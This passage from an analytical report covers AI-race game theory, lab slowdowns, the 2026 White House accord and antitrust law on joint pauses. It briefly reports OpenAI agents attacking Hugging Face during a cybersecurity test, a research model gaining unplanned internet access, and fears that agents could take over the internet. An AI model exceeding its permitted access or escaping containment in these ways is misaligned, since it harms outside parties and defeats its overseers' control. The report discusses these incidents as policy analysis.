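| Gan | Early finishers have better odds | Rises with speed | One choice | All labs | Each lab ignores most of the danger it creates, and speed helps it win |
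| Fudenberg and Koh | Continuous profits | Starts above a safety threshold | Speed can change at any time | Both firms | Firms can see and answer a rival's change of speed |
| Choi and colleagues | Market share, with more for the first firm | Each product may be unsafe | Release now or test first | The firm at fault and the public | Being first pays, and a rival's release gives information |
| Tsoy | Sales to shared customers | Accidents fall with safety data | The supplier invests before its customers do | Companies using the model | Safer companies win business from rivals |
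| Ord | Being first to human-level AI | Rises as labs cut safety | A race in which labs can make agreements | All labs | Every lab prefers some other outcome to a very unsafe race |

Some of the models' results depend on a single assumption. In Choi and colleagues' example with perfect tests, both firms would wait if being first brought no lasting advantage. In Tsoy's model, if the companies sold unrelated products, none could take customers from another, and each would invest exactly as much as was best for the industry.

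Timing matters just as much for Fudenberg and Koh's firms. If the two level firms with a 9% yearly risk had to choose one speed and keep it forever, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing together would still be worth 4.00 times their current yearly profit, but a firm that raced against a pacing rival would get 4.17. If the rival raced, a firm would get 3.45 by racing too and only 2.56 by pacing.

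## September to December 2026: attempts to slow down together, and competition law

In several of these models, all the labs would be better off under a common rule. In the second half of 2026, the leaders of rival labs said publicly that AI development should slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their own work, but by early December the labs had not agreed on a shared limit. By then, four companies were being sued over an alleged agreement on such a limit.

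### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other labs, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents. Sam Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

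On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

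OpenAI announced another pause on 18 August, a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) notes that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards.

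On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking labs to improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and he feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents like those in the July attack could take over much of the internet. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about alignment from the models of that time. They could learn much more from current models, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

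Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that its employees have. They check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
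- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. A few days before the essay, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) had reported the Trump administration's objection that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

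### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. When it resumed, it ran frontier training without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

These pauses show that a lab with close rivals can stop some of its work. OpenAI also lost little ground by pausing. It was just behind Anthropic on the ECI when it announced the August pause, and it took first place 16 days later with GPT-6 Astra. The September pause lasted 11 days, equivalent to about 0.4 ECI points of progress at a rate of 14 points a year, and OpenAI kept first place until November.

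But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop. A lab that can't contain its models risks lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own computers. So the pauses are weak evidence that a lab would slow down to prevent harm that falls mostly on other people.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

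Gan describes four layers of checks that each company agreed to. The company's internal controls will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team will make sure the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the company's board will oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

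The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast a company may develop AI, and it doesn't require companies to publish their audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would join a committee to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

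Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is a serious weakness, because an auditor asked only whether a company ran its planned tests may approve a programme that tests for the wrong dangers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026).

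Of the eight companies within about six months of the best model that September, five signed. The other three, all Chinese, did not, so "the whole industry" is an exaggeration.

### Why the accord does not slow the race in Gan's model

In Gan's model, a lab delays only if the danger it avoids outweighs what it loses by earning profits later and having a smaller chance of winning the commercial prize. The accord lets each lab choose how much computing power it uses for capability research, so a lab gains as much by moving faster as it did before the accord.

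Audits could still make the labs safer by leading them to do more safety research, though the labs would also speed up. Even if every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety research, the probability of disaster would be 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. Audits might instead make safety research more productive, but in the cases Gan tests, faster racing usually cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

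Turning the accord into law would make its checks compulsory, but in the model it wouldn't change how fast the labs move. A voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't work either, because if all the labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, each could gain by speeding up again.

Gan's conclusion is about incentives, and the accord could slow a lab in ways that Gan's model leaves out. A real board, unlike the labs in that model, might delay an AI system after an auditor finds a serious fault. Audits could also support the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if rivals learned what the auditors found, which the accord doesn't provide for.

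### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that no incident prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. With this wait, a lab that produced a new best model every ten weeks would do its capability research with the previous model a fifth of the time.

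If the delay holds back Anthropic's next model by the full six weeks, Anthropic will lose about 1.6 points of progress on the ECI, at a rate of 14 points a year. That is about a third of the five-point gain that put Claude Fable 5.2 in first place three weeks earlier.

The benefit to everyone else may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks. The group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so it may be inclined to find a short delay inadequate.

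A small effect is plausible, though, because rivals can keep working and Anthropic can make up some of the lost time. In Gan's equations, if a lab with growing computing power did no capability research for the first six weeks of the takeoff period, it would finish only about 15 days late, because it would do the postponed work with more chips. Halving its research for the whole period would lengthen that period only from 18 months to 22. Anthropic is continuing some research during its delay, so it may lose even less time. If another lab was going to develop a dangerous ability first, Anthropic's delay won't postpone that ability much.

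### How much one lab can achieve alone

Gan also calculates what happens if one of three labs slows down for the whole takeoff period and the other two choose their best response. At the start, the labs use half of their computing power for capability research, and the probability of disaster is 75%.

| Research share of the slower lab | Research share of each rival | Probability of disaster if one lab slows | Probability if all three slow to the same share | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
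|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even in the first row, where the lab almost stops capability research for years, the probability of disaster is 57%. Most of the improvement comes from the lab's own models. If its rivals had carried on as before, the probability would have been about 61%, so their response lowers it by only four points.

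The 27% partly reflects Gan's choice to measure success by the probability of disaster. Removing one source of danger lowers that probability less when the total danger is high, because another source may cause the disaster anyway. If success is measured by cumulative hazard instead, the same lab achieves about two-fifths as much as the common rule.

Rivals may not slow down in response to a smaller step like Anthropic's. When one lab slows down, the others are more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a disaster. That is a reason for caution, but extra speed may also improve their chances more than before. With three labs, these effects cancel out when the prize is worth three times what each lab keeps if it doesn't win, which is the ratio Gan assumes. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

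Amodei expects restraint to spread through hiring, which Gan's model doesn't include. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was their reason. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for outside evaluators or better filters, which a rival can copy without stopping work. Rivals will be harder to persuade to copy a delay, because Anthropic's delay gives them a chance to get ahead. By early December, too little time had passed to see whether any lab would follow Anthropic.

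### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

In Gan's model, the common rule works much better than one lab's restraint, but labs that agreed on such a rule among themselves could break US competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually judge an agreement in one of two ways. They treat openly anti-competitive agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal "per se", without weighing possible benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which compares the benefits to competition with the harms.

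A joint pause is hard to classify under competition law. Suppose three labs agree to tell one another when a model fails a safety test, and then all stop development until they have a solution. Felstead thinks this could be the most practical and useful safety measure available. But a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output, a classic offence under the Sherman Act, because it would delay new models for customers.

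An agreement between labs to slow down may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had banned its members from bidding competitively, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is harmful. Labs would have a similar problem if they argued that racing makes AI dangerous, although they could try to show that a particular limit leads to better products.

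OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would probably need the other project's consent to assist it. Felstead argues that the two might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

The table shows how the law might apply to different kinds of cooperation. The details of each agreement would matter.

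| What the labs do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One lab delays its own model | No agreement, so Section 1 does not apply |
| Labs develop a shared test for dangerous abilities, and each decides what to do with the results | Probably the rule of reason |
| Labs carry out joint safety research | The rule of reason, if the project qualifies under the law on research ventures |
| Labs agree not to train or release a model until a certain date | Possibly an illegal restriction of output |

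The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the actual loss, whereas an antitrust plaintiff can ordinarily recover three times that amount. If ten million subscribers each lost $30, the companies would owe $900 million under the ordinary rule but $300 million under the act. The act covers joint experiments, prototype tests and exchanges of research, so it could protect a lot of safety work, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

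The accord avoids some of this risk because it concerns safety checks and doesn't limit each lab's speed. But it is not a law and doesn't exempt its signatories from the Sherman Act. Gan cites a law firm's view that the companies' regular meetings to set standards may still raise antitrust concerns.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

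The subscribers will probably need more than public statements to show that the companies had an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers accused phone companies of agreeing not to compete in one another's regions. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had to allege facts that plausibly suggested an agreement, and that similar behaviour alone wasn't enough. Several AI executives may support a slowdown because the same incidents alarmed them, rather than because they agreed to. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

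Private messages in which the labs exchanged promises about their training schedules would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays don't look like the result of such promises, because the companies paused at different times and for different periods, and gave different reasons.

In early December the case was 11 weeks old, and there was no known ruling. Courts often take longer than that to decide whether an antitrust suit can even proceed. Felstead notes that fear of legal costs and bad publicity may stop labs from working together even when they would eventually win in court.

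### What a waiver or guidance would change

Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the law on research ventures to allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce risk. The restrictions would need a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous ability, as well as a time limit and outside review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Such a law would protect warnings about dangerous models, but not necessarily a joint pause.

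Regulators could act sooner by issuing guidance. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be open to new guidelines. A group of labs could also ask the Justice Department how it would apply the law to a specific plan.

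Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is easier to withdraw than an exemption if companies abuse it. It would also reduce the legal risk of safety standards and joint research, because labs would know what regulators planned to challenge.

But guidance doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs. The subscribers could have sued even if regulators had approved of everything the labs did. The experts' preferred option would therefore leave labs exposed to lawsuits like the one they already face, and it would help least with a joint limit on speed. A well-drafted exemption from Congress would protect labs better, but it would also be more dangerous if they used it to hide an ordinary cartel.

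The government could also set the limit itself. Labs that obey a law aren't making an agreement with one another, and a law could bind a company that would never join an agreement voluntarily. In his second essay, Amodei proposed AI legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wanted it to limit how fast AI can improve itself and to govern the overall pace of frontier AI development. He still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

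### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits, as Fudenberg and Koh note. A joint slowdown could be profitable because the labs would save money on research without falling behind one another, while their customers would get worse models. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This would make it easier for a cautious lab to slow down, but a critic could reasonably reply that cartels offer their members the same benefit.

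Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can lead to a race to the bottom, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, Anthropic would benefit from rules that kept the labs in their current order.

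A limit on the rate of improvement can preserve the leader's advantage or shrink it, depending on which companies it covers. Suppose a challenger is eight points behind the leader and improves by 22 points a year, while the leader improves by 14. The challenger will catch up in a year. If a rule limits both to seven points a year, the gap will stay at eight points. If the rule covers only companies at the frontier, the challenger can keep improving at 22 points a year and will catch up in about six months.

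Amodei has repeatedly argued that regulation should exempt smaller companies that aren't at the frontier, according to Lawfare. This answers much of the criticism, because the exemption would help challengers catch up. But the limit would still apply to them just as they were about to overtake the leaders. The exemption also makes the administration's worry about China more serious, because Chinese labs outside the rule could catch up in the same way. Amodei's response is to keep chip export controls while seeking an agreement with China.

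Customers would also get some benefit that the critics leave out. In Gan's model, racing labs use 45% of their computing power to serve customers. Under the common rule they would use almost 95%, so at any given time they could run more than twice as many requests on models of the same size. Customers would wait longer for better models but might pay less for the existing ones. Gan cautions that the model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would be better off overall.

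Amodei also replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Its own six-week delay is better evidence of this than its support for a joint limit, because a lab that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. But a delay that short is a small sacrifice for a company in first place, and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.
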